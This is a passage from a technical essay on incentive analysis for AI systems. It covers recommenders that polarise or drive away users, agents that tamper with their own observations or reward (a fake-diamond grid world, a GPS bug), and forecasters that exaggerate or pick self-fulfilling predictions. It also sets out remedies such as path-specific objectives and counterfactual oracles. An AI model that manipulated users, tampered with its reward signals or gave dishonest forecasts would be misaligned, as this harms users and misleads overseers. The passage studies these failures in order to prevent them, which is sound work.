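Since the post determines the opinion, only two of these combinations can occur. The user clicks on the political post with probability 0.8 and on the apolitical post with probability 0.5, so the optimal policy shows the political post. For the nested counterfactual, we keep the political post but give the user the opinion that the apolitical post would have left. That user is moderate and clicks with probability 0.4. This differs from 0.8, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. The political post is the better choice only because it polarises the user. If users stayed moderate whatever they saw, the apolitical post would be better, with a click probability of 0.5 rather than 0.4.

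With other click probabilities, the recommender would polarise users without any such incentive. If polarised and moderate users alike clicked on political posts with probability 0.8 and apolitical posts with probability 0.5, the optimal policy would still show political posts and polarise users. But the nested counterfactual would also be 0.8, so polarisation would be a side effect. This makes precise the distinction Krueger's group drew between changing users incidentally and having an incentive to change them.

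The definition requires only that the two utilities differ, not that the influence improve performance. If moderate users clicked on political posts with probability 0.9 and the other figures stayed as in the table, the political post would still be the better choice, at 0.8 against 0.5. Polarisation would now reduce the recommender's expected clicks, but the definition would still count an instrumental control incentive, because those clicks would depend on the user's resulting opinion. Input steering has to improve performance, so an instrumental control incentive does not establish it without a check on the direction of the effect.

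An instrumental control incentive also doesn't imply value of control in the same model. With the click rates in the table, a recommender that could set the user's opinion would still get at most 0.8, which it already gets. Value of control measures what additional control would be worth, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns influence the decision already has.

The graphical criterion is simple. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node:

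$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, a different decision cannot change $X$. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility node, a change in $X$ cannot change the utility. In either case, the two utilities in the definition are equal, so there is no incentive. To prove the other direction, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. The optimal decision, 1, yields a utility of 1, while the nested counterfactual for decision 0 yields a utility of 0.

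In the recommender's diagram, a path leads from the posts through the user's influenced opinions to clicks, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, but not on the user's original opinions, which the posts cannot affect. Carey's group relates this to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that reinforcement learning on clicks changes people in ways that make them more predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

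### Improving and corrupting later observations

A decision can also improve the outcome by changing what the system observes later. In the fitness example, better firmware would make the tracker's step count more accurate. This wouldn't by itself make anyone fitter, but it would let the system recommend a better calorie intake. The 2019 paper on incentives calls this an incentive for information, as opposed to an incentive for direct control.

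Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a general rule to tell the two apart. If every path from an observation to a utility node passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative about something else. A recommender might have this reason to show a new reader one story from each section, since the reader's clicks would then be more informative about which stories to show next.

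An agent can gain by making an observation *less* accurate if its reward also depends on that observation directly. This is a common situation, because a reward function usually works from sensor readings or logs and has no direct access to the state of the world. Everitt and Hutter's model represents the observation at time $t$ as

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the sensors turn that state into an observation. If the agent's action can change how the sensors work, the diagram contains the path

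$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

and the agent may get more reward by distorting the observation than by doing its task. One hypothetical example is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets it appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving.

The paper describes a small grid world in which an agent has to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Whenever the agent steps on a certain square, a fake diamond appears on part of its view and stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without delivering any real diamonds.

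Some influence on observations is harmless. For example, a robot that turns its head changes how its camera relates to the world. Everitt and Hutter's paper therefore reserves "tampering" for changes outside the range that the designers intended. The path in the diagram is the same for intended and unintended changes, so someone has to judge what the designers intended. The paper mentions the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' emotional state to get more likes. If this is true, and if the algorithms' task is to serve useful content, the paper would count this as an existing case of tampering.

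If an agent and its reward function share the same observations, an agent that corrupts them may lose information it needs to choose later actions, which partly offsets the gain from tampering. If they use separate observations, the agent can distort the reward function's observations without impairing its own, so its overall incentive to tamper is stronger.

The same trade-off could arise on a news site that uses its click log both to compute reward and to learn readers' tastes. A headline that everyone clicks on raises the reward but reveals nothing about a reader's tastes, so the recommender may choose worse articles later. If the site learned readers' tastes from a survey instead, the recommender would lose nothing by filling the log with such clicks.

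### Two visits, an inner loop and an outer loop

A diagram has to cover at least two visits to represent input steering. On visit $t$, a reader $X_t$ arrives, the recommender shows an article $A_t$, and $U_t$ is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise. The click depends on the reader and the article. The first article also affects who the second reader is.

Suppose the click rates are the same as before and the first reader follows politics. If the recommender shows the election report, this reader comes back. If it shows the football report, the reader leaves for good and a football follower arrives instead. On the second visit, the recommender matches the article to the reader. The election report brings 0.6 expected clicks now and 0.6 on the second visit, for a total of 1.2. The football report brings 0.4 now and 0.9 on the second visit, for a total of 1.3.

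A decision-maker that counts both clicks does better to drive the politics follower away. Its diagram contains the path

$$A_1 \to X_2 \to U_2$$

and the numbers confirm an instrumental control incentive on the next reader. If we keep the football report on the first visit but bring back the politics follower for the second, the expected total falls from 1.3 to $0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0$.

Now suppose training credits the first article only with the first click. For this decision, $U_1$ is the only utility node. No path leads from $A_1$ through $X_2$ to $U_1$, because the next reader arrives after the first click. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive on the next reader, whatever the click rates are. In this example, the optimal choice is the election report.

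The second click also changes the policy, but training credits it to the second article, which is chosen after the reader has arrived, so no path leads from $A_2$ back to $X_2$. The choice of the first article can influence who comes next, but it gets no credit for that reader's click. A football follower would click on the second article with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, but choosing that article can't change who the reader is. In the framework's terms, the next reader has value of control for the second choice, but neither choice has an instrumental control incentive on the next reader.

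An outer loop instead decides which policy to keep. Everitt and colleagues note that a diagram with one decision can model the choice of a policy for a whole sequence of steps, so we can give the outer loop a decision node $\Pi$ with arrows to both $A_1$ and $A_2$. The two articles become structure nodes, because the chosen policy now determines them. Suppose the outer loop compares a policy that matches each article to the reader with one that shows everybody the football report. It scores each policy by the click rate on the second visit, much as the outer loop in Krueger's experiments scored learners on the last step of an interval. The matching policy scores 0.6 because it keeps the politics follower, while the football-only policy replaces that reader and scores 0.9.

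The outer loop's diagram contains the path

$$\Pi \to A_1 \to X_2 \to U_2$$

so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the next reader. In this example the incentive exists. If we keep the football-only policy but give it the reader whom the matching policy would have retained, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Driving away the politics follower therefore pays for the outer loop and not for the inner loop, although the site, the readers and the articles are the same for both. The two diagrams differ only in what the decision is and which clicks count as its utility.

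The choice of utility nodes helps connect the diagrams to the distinction between present and revealed incentives. Krueger and colleagues describe the work by Everitt's group as concerned with which incentives are present, and a diagram with a utility node for every visit represents those incentives. If an analyst includes only the utility that training credits to a decision, the diagram instead represents what that training would reward. This comes closer to showing whether training reveals the incentive, but it doesn't settle the question, because real learning algorithms don't always find the optimal policy for the utility they are given.

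### Optimal policies and trained networks

All four concepts describe what optimal policies for a given objective would do. Carey and colleagues state that their analysis does not depend on the system's architecture and assumes the system is capable enough to attain utility. They consider it an advantage that this approach can assess a whole training regime, whereas other methods assess one trained model at a time. But a particular recommender may fall well short of the optimal policy or depart from it systematically.

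A missing path is also stronger evidence than an existing one, because an arrow from one variable to another means only that the second can depend on the first, not that it does. So Everitt and colleagues write in the reward-tampering paper that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. To show that one is present, the analyst also needs numbers, such as the click rates above.

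Even the absence of a path guarantees nothing about a learner that does not reach the optimum. In the prisoner's dilemma unit test, no path led from the Q-learning agents' current move through the next state to the reward they were credited with, yet some of them mostly cooperated. Population-based training also favoured cooperators on a single step's reward, even though there was no directed path from the outer loop's latest round of copying to the move that preceded it.

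Even if there is a path and a calculation confirms an incentive, it doesn't follow that the trained network represents the next reader or aims at a particular kind of audience. The reward-tampering paper leaves open whether a system would need advanced causal reasoning to act on an instrumental goal. It also explicitly addresses the objective used in training, not any objective the trained model may have acquired.

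In a footnote to the 2019 paper on incentives, Everitt and colleagues suggest that causal graphs and influence diagrams can represent two stances described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A causal graph can represent the *physical stance*, in which we explain a thing by its mechanism, and an influence diagram can represent the *intentional stance*, in which we treat it as an agent with goals. An analyst who gives the recommender a decision node and a utility node has therefore already chosen to treat it as an agent, so the diagram is not evidence that it is one.

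## Removing the incentive, and what the diagrams miss

A causal influence diagram that admits an incentive to polarise users also suggests how to remove it. Designers can't stop posts from affecting opinions, but they choose the reward, so they can look for one that doesn't depend on the opinions the posts produce.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the utility node, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has a reason to choose posts that suit the user, because those posts raise predicted clicks.

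A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), which criticizes this proposal, gives an example of how the proposal changes a recommender's choices. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and the user may leave instead of clicking on the next one. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks on one panda post grows fond enough of pandas to click on all the later ones. Five panda posts therefore bring $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ expected clicks, while five cat posts bring about 0.97. If the reward ignores the growing fondness for pandas, the panda posts score only about 0.66, and the recommender shows cats.

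The redesign works only if the model predicts what users would click on if they still held their original opinions. Everitt and colleagues warn against a model that includes the effects of earlier posts, and suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered it alone. Carey and colleagues had suggested learning the model from data in which each user sees only one post. The same commenter objects that this would leave much less training data and might make the recommendations much worse. Real sites also have to pool clicks from many users to estimate anyone's tastes, which makes it hard to separate a user's original opinions from those the site has already influenced.

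### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. The method divides the state of the world into a robust part, which the system may use to gain reward, and a delicate part, which the system should not use as a means to an end. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Political beliefs are one candidate, since it may be unethical for designers to rank them.

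A path-specific objective scores an action only by the effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state. To compute the score, we suppose that the system takes action $a$, but that the delicate variables $\mathbf{Z}$ take the values they would have had under some default action $\bar{a}$. Up to a constant, the score is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},\, a}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that we assume the system will follow afterwards.

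In the example with political and apolitical posts, if the user's opinion is delicate and the apolitical post is the default, the calculation treats the user as moderate whichever post the recommender shows. The political post scores 0.4 and the apolitical post 0.5, so the recommender chooses the apolitical one. The site loses clicks as a result, because the political post would actually have brought 0.8.

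The recommender's choice depends on which post is the default. If the default were the political post, the calculation would treat every user as polarised. The political post would score 0.8 and the apolitical one 0.3, so the recommender would keep polarising users. It would still have no instrumental control incentive to do so, because the opinion used in the score would not depend on the post it chose.

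In a toy problem from the same paper, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching an ice cream by a long path, on which the ice cream melts, and 10 for reaching it by a short path. A person blocks the short path, but the agent can push the person into a river. A standard agent does so and collects 10. Farquhar's group made the person's position delicate and scored each action as if the person would stay put, which led the agent to take the long path. They then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. If a random action pushed the person into the river, the agent then took the short path. The objective removes the reason to push but lets the agent respond to where the person actually is.

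Unlike a penalty for changes in users' opinions, a path-specific objective gives a recommender no reason to interfere when a user changes their mind because of something they read elsewhere.

To set the values of the delicate variables, designers can simulate how the variables would develop under a policy they trust, which Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled option. They can also apply a simple rule for how the variables normally change, or hold them at their current values. Farquhar and colleagues count the predicted-click redesign as a case of holding them fixed, because it uses a frozen model of the user's preferences.

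### A test on the simulated news site

Farquhar's group tried the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, again with population-based training. They trained for 2,000 steps and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. They treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, assuming that a site may build loyalty through good service but should not try to change what people like.

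The experiment changed only the score that the outer loop used to compare recommenders. One version scored each recommender as if readers still had their initial interests. Another used the interests that readers would have developed if the site had picked articles at random. A third scored recommenders as if each reader type's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step.

All three versions slowed the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts, though the version with random articles did slightly better. None of them meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger's group had tried, initially produced less drift because it slowed learning, but later it improved accuracy and led to more drift.

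As Farquhar's group intended, the intervention did not change how fast loyalties shifted. This leaves open one of the two routes to a more predictable audience. The outer loop could still favour recommenders that retained predictable readers and lost the rest. Designers could make loyalty delicate too, but the score would then also give no credit for readers who came back because the recommendations were good. Someone has to decide which influences are acceptable, which the paper describes as a complicated ethical decision.

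### Influence without an incentive

Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift on the simulated site. An accurate recommender shows the same topics more often, so it changes users' interests faster, with or without an incentive to change them.

Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar's group compares a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses in the right places but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet.

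A small change to the post example shows what happens without stability. Suppose moderate users click on political posts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, while the other click rates stay the same. With the apolitical post as the default, the political post scores 0.6 and the apolitical post scores 0.5. The recommender therefore shows everyone the political post and polarises them all, although the objective does not reward this.

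This worry is realistic if the posts that most interest people also tend to radicalise them, and Farquhar's group raises that possibility. The group also hypothesises that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while being influenced from many directions. One harmful example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but the paper calls proving stability an open problem. As the commenter on the predicted-click proposal points out, if every post available to a recommender changes opinions, the recommender will change opinions however the posts are scored.

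A 2025 version of the work by Carey and colleagues adds a concept for such cases, the *impact incentive*, which concerns a variable that an agent will affect, whether intentionally or not. This is closer to what a user might want to know, since polarisation can do the same harm whether or not the recommender gains from it.

### Estimating situations that never occur

Path-specific objectives also require information that may be impossible to obtain. Suppose an article makes a reader visit more often. The extra visits bring more clicks, which the objective should count. They also expose the reader to more articles, which change the reader's interests. The objective should ignore the clicks that result from this change. To score the article, we would need to know how often a reader would click if they had the visiting habits of people who saw the article and the interests of people who saw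 the default article.

Experiments cannot identify such quantities without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step. Designers can compute them in a simulation by replaying the same history with one variable changed. On a real site, they would need assumptions about how readers change and at least partial measurements of readers' beliefs or interests. Farquhar and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as the values it assigns to the delicate variables do not depend on the system's action.

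Armstrong and Gorman show how a system could behave as if the incentive were still there. Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon was decisive and buys one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers have the system predict purchases from the player's ranking of weapons before the match instead of the ranking afterwards.

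This works when the system chooses between an opponent with an ordinary sword and one with an expensive, flashy sword. The player learns to use a sword equally well from either match, and the only relevant difference is that the flashy sword distorts the player's ranking. Once the original ranking is restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the misleading opponent.

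A variant of the example uses an expensive mace instead of the flashy sword. A player who loses to the mace overrates it and also learns how to use one. In the system's data, players who know how to use a mace always overrate it, so a model in which players buy the mace because they overrate it fits the data as well as one in which they buy it because they know how to use it. If the system has learned the second model, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching players with opponents who carry a mace.

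The problem arises because knowledge and ranking carry information about each other, so one can act as a proxy for the other. More data may help, but players who learned to use the mace without overrating it will be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then base its treatment of all players on this one case. Armstrong and Gorman also expect learned models to keep favouring the actions that were best before the redesign.

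A recommender could fail in the same way. Election reports may make readers more interested in politics and also teach them who the candidates are. If the designers hold only interest fixed, a click model can predict the extra clicks from what readers know about the candidates, and the recommender will keep making readers more interested in politics.

One of the researchers behind the incentive framework replied to Armstrong and Gorman that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced. The group had adopted the term "instrumental control incentive" partly to distinguish control as a subgoal from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the system can learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. In the mace example, the learned model gives the system an incentive to change the player's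 knowledge, and it can do so only by choosing the match that also distorts the ranking. The diagram correctly shows no path through the ranking, but the player is still not protected.

The commenter who gave the panda example suggested treating knowledge the same way as the ranking, by using its value from before the match. This would block that proxy, but each additional variable held fixed makes the system less able to raise purchases. The commenter notes that once enough variables are fixed, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

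### When the reward depends on how users react

The predicted-click redesign has another weakness. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that developers commonly fit click models to past user data. A model fitted this way reflects how earlier users reacted to the posts they saw.

In the post example, users who saw a political post were already polarised when they decided whether to click. A model fitted to these clicks predicts a click probability of 0.8 for the political post and 0.5 for the apolitical one. A recommender that maximises predicted clicks will therefore show the political post and polarise its users, just as one that maximises real clicks would. If earlier users had stayed moderate whatever they saw, the model would have predicted 0.4 for the political post, and the recommender would have chosen the apolitical one. Its policy depends on how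 posts affect opinions, although its diagram has no path through those opinions to utility. Collecting only one post per user would not help in this example, because a single post changes the user's opinion before the click.

To represent this dependence, Kenton's group adds a *mechanism node* for every variable in the diagram. The node stands for the rule that determines the variable, such as how a user's opinion responds to a post. An arrow between two mechanism nodes means that changing one rule changes the other. With a click model fitted to past data, the extended diagram contains the path

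$$\tilde{H}_2 \to \tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$$

where $\tilde{H}_2$ is the rule for how opinions respond to posts, $\tilde{U}$ is the rule for predicting clicks and $\tilde{D}$ is the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues regard influence as goal-directed when the system would adapt its policy to changes in how that influence works, so they interpret this path as a sign that the recommender influences users in a goal-directed way.

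Kenton and colleagues accept that Everitt's group probably had a different procedure in mind, like the one Farquhar's group later described. But the ordinary diagram is the same for both procedures, so it cannot show which one the designers used. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentives read from such a diagram are reliable only if no mechanism except a decision's policy depends on another mechanism. They consider this assumption often reasonable and suggest that researchers might extend the method to cases where it fails. For a recommender, it fails whenever the developers fit the reward to records of how users responded.

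The same paper discusses a related mistake in choosing which parts of a system to treat as decision-makers. Some reinforcement learners have a *critic*, which estimates the reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, which takes the action the critic rates highest. If an analyst models only the critic as an agent, the diagram shows no incentive to influence the world, because the critic's objective is only to estimate accurately. Yet the actor and critic together learn to choose actions that bring reward. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis. Kenton's group replies that a correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent definitions don't apply to it. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does show the expected incentive.

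A news site might divide the work in the same way, with one component that predicts clicks and another that shows the article with the highest prediction. Neither component's objective has to include an article's effect on the reader, so analysing the predictor alone would miss an incentive of the site as a whole.

### Why an incentive is not yet a goal

Both redesigns change what an optimal policy would do. The method in *Discovering Agents* likewise assumes that every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation. Neither guarantees anything about learners that exploit correlations, like the Q-learning agents that cooperated with their past selves.

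Farquhar's group says that an agent trained on a path-specific objective does not *intend* to affect the delicate state. But the paper bases this notion of intention on incentives, so it applies regardless of how the agent works inside.

In the version of the post example where moderate users click on political posts with probability 0.6, a recommender trained on real clicks shows the political post. There is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, because the click probability would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 if the user stayed moderate. A recommender trained on the path-specific objective has no such incentive, but it also shows the political post. Each policy could be a single line of code that always shows the political post, with nothing in it that represents opinions. By the paper's definition, the first recommender would intend to polarise its users and the second would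 not, even though the two programs were identical and only their training objectives differed.

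## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the outcome that determines its score, just as a lurid headline can get an immediate click. Myopic training doesn't guard against either effect, because each occurs entirely within a single step.

If a news site shows beside each story the probability that the reader will click on it, and readers treat a high number as a recommendation, a high prediction makes a click more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions that influence their own targets *performative*. Their first example is a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change traffic, and share price forecasts change what people buy and sell.

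### Stable and optimal forecasts

Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\ell$ the loss, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results when people use the model. Perdomo's group defines two kinds of solution. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it causes:

$$\theta_{PS} = \operatorname{argmin}_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

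A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data which that other model would cause:

$$\theta_{PO} = \operatorname{argmin}_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

In the first formula, the data stay the same while we compare models. In the second, each model brings its own data.

On the news site, suppose a reader clicks with probability $q = 0.3 + 0.5p$, where $p$ is the probability that the site prints. If the site scores its forecasts by squared error, the expected loss is

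$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term measures how far the printed probability is from the true one. The second measures how uncertain the click is, and is largest when the reader is equally likely to click or not.

The stable forecast, the one that comes true, is 0.6. Its loss is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. To find the optimal forecast, we substitute $0.3 + 0.5p$ for $q$, and the loss simplifies to $0.3 - 0.1p$. This is lowest at $p = 1$, so the optimal forecast is a certain click. Readers then click 80% of the time, and the loss is 0.20. The forecast is wrong by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the loss, but the uncertainty term falls from 0.24 to 0.16.

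The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that an optimal model need not be the best one for the data it produces. For readers who click 80% of the time, a forecast of 0.8 would have a loss of 0.16. But if the site prints 0.8, those readers click 70% of the time instead, and the loss is 0.22.

The optimal forecast is not always so extreme. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of heads is one half, plus a bias $\mu$, plus $\varepsilon$ times the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. The stable forecast exceeds one half by $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one by $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the forecasts are about 0.64 and 0.75. They also prove that a stable and an optimal model can differ by at most

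$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

where $\varepsilon$ now measures how strongly the data respond to the model, $L$ how strongly the loss responds to the data, and $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves. For the news site the limit is 0.5, and the two forecasts are 0.4 apart. When forecasts have little influence, the difference is small.

### Training that takes the data as given

Suppose the site first prints 0.3 and retrains its model on the resulting clicks. Readers who see 0.3 click 45% of the time, so the next model prints 0.45. Readers then click 52.5% of the time, and the model after that prints 0.525. Each round halves the distance to 0.6. If the site started at the optimal forecast of 1.0, retraining would lower it to 0.8, then 0.7, and on towards 0.6.

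Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data do not change too much when the model changes. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) also looks for stable models by repeated retraining, but lets the data depend on the network's predictions instead of directly on its parameters.

When the outcome responds more strongly to the forecast, there may be no stable forecast. In another of Perdomo's examples, the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is at least one half and always 1 if it is lower. This might happen if all drivers avoided a road whenever a jam seemed likely. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. The optimal forecast is exactly one half, even though the road is then always clear.

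Gradient descent on recorded clicks also leads to the stable forecast, provided each update uses fresh data. The update treats the click as a fact and asks only how the forecast should have differed. With $q$ held constant, the slope of the expected loss is

$$2(p - q) = p - 0.6$$

which is zero at 0.6 and pulls the forecast back from either side. The full slope also includes the effect of the forecast on the reader:

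$$(p - 0.6) + (1 - 2p)\frac{dq}{dp} = (p - 0.6) + (0.5 - p) = -0.1$$

A learner that followed the full slope would raise its forecast to 1. The two procedures use the same loss and readers, and differ only in whether the update includes the second term.

The AI researcher Abram Demski discusses this omission in *Partial Agency* (2019), which describes supervised learning as optimisation "in one direction", because the learner changes its beliefs when they don't match the world. This is also called a *stop-gradient*, since the update passes through only one of the two routes to the loss. Demski accepts that a network might learn by chance to manipulate its data, if the parts that arrange an easy question also benefit from it. He considers this fragile, because other parts of the network can answer the easy question equally well without giving anything up to arrange it.

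Reinforcement learning with REINFORCE, by contrast, moves the forecast towards 1.0 even with a discount factor of zero, because the score it learns from already includes the forecast's effect on the reader. In Krueger's terms, the incentive to exaggerate is present in both cases, but it is hidden from a learner that retrains on recorded clicks and revealed to one that learns from its score.

An outer loop can also reveal the incentive to influence readers. If each forecaster has its own readers, one that always prints 1.0 has a lower average loss than one that prints 0.6, so the outer loop will copy the one that prints 1.0. This advantage shrinks if many forecasters share the same readers and the site prints their average, because each forecaster then has little influence.

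Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can have much higher losses than optimal ones, and develop algorithms that minimise the loss directly, taking the model's influence into account. This makes sense for a bank that wants to lose less money on loans, but it is less attractive when the loss measures error and the model can reduce it by changing people.

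### The Predict-O-Matic

In Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company's employees disagree about how its machine, which predicts almost anything, will behave. An intern argues that several forecasts might each come true if the machine announced them, so it would have to choose among them somehow. A mathematician replies that the learning algorithm only moves the machine's outputs towards past observations. The outputs might settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, but they could also cycle or wander.

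An economist compares the machine's inner workings to a prediction market, where traders profit by improving on the current forecast. This suggests a different danger, since a trader who could cause events nobody else foresaw would profit by making the world *less* predictable. Demski later wrote that he did not endorse any character's view, and that the ending partly meant nobody had got it right.

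The news site has only one self-fulfilling forecast, so the intern's problem does not arise there. It does arise in an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints $p$, the probability of a run is

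$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all come true. If a newspaper keeps retraining its model, its forecast ends up at 0.1 when it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 when it starts above. The starting point matters a great deal to the bank, but the procedure never compares a world with a bank run to a world without one.

A forecaster that minimises squared error while accounting for its own influence does make that comparison. Among the three honest forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9 tie with an expected loss of 0.09, while 0.6 has a loss of 0.24. If the forecaster may also exaggerate, it does best to announce that a run is certain. This raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and gives a loss of 0.054, compared with about 0.078 for the best forecast near the calm end.

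A machine might also calculate a self-fulfilling forecast before announcing anything. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) gives a general way to do this for a learner whose user, Bob, relies on it to make decisions. The learner first models how Bob behaves, with its model of itself as one of the inputs. It then uses that model to build a forecast that Bob will confirm if he believes it. The simplest case would be a news site that knew how its readers responded and solved $p = 0.3 + 0.5p$ before publishing a number.

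### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that an honest forecast gets the best expected score. It is *strictly* proper if every other forecast does worse. Squared error has this property, and so does the logarithmic loss that developers use to train language models. The guarantee that honesty scores best assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld's group studied how far this guarantee holds when the forecast does affect the outcome. They counted a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

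They first show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence, as the news site's readers do. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest.

If the news site prints slightly more than 0.6, the penalty for dishonesty is the square of a small gap, while the gain from a more predictable outcome grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration. A small enough exaggeration therefore always gives a net gain, unless the forecast has no influence at that point or the honest forecast is exactly 0.5, where shifting readers slightly makes the outcome barely more predictable.

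When a forecast over two outcomes is scored by squared error, the best-scoring probability can be wrong by at most half the strength of the forecast's influence. The site's readers respond with strength 0.5, so the limit is 0.25. The forecast of 1.0 is wrong by 0.2. In simulations of 948 randomly generated worlds with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution.

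With two outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as we like, as long as we know a limit on the forecast's influence. But such a rule has to penalize mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to offering a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. A model trained this way might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

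They therefore recommend keeping the score but holding the distribution of outcomes fixed while choosing the forecast, then updating the distribution and repeating. Retraining and gradient descent on recorded clicks both do this. A prediction market comes close if each trader has little influence on the market's forecast. They think a model trained this way could be safer, because its forecasts would be honest and it would not select among self-fulfilling forecasts for any purpose. The self-fulfilling forecast it reached would still depend on where it started.

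### Forecasts that nobody reads

In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists performativity among the fundamental problems with oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a separate subsystem occasionally hides the answer from users. The oracle always gives the answer that would best predict the future on those occasions.

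A news site could do this by hiding the printed probability on a random fraction of visits and scoring the forecaster only on those. Suppose readers who see no number click 30% of the time. The three kinds of forecaster then compare as follows:

| Forecaster | Prints | Readers who see it click | Expected loss on those readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.3 | 45% | 0.27 |
| Stable | 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 |
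| Optimal | 1.0 | 80% | 0.20 |

The counterfactual forecaster gains nothing by influencing readers, because it is scored only on forecasts that no one reads. Its forecasts describe what would happen if no one saw them, so they can be wrong when people do. Sometimes users want this. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes, users who ask an oracle what might go wrong hope to prevent it. A good answer to them is therefore a forecast that turns out false because they read it and acted on it.

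Hiding the answer must also stop it from influencing the outcome. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* observes that if someone can build one oracle, others probably exist. If a second site runs the same forecaster and publishes the same number, readers may see it there even when the first site hides it. The forecast then affects the clicks that the first site uses to score it.

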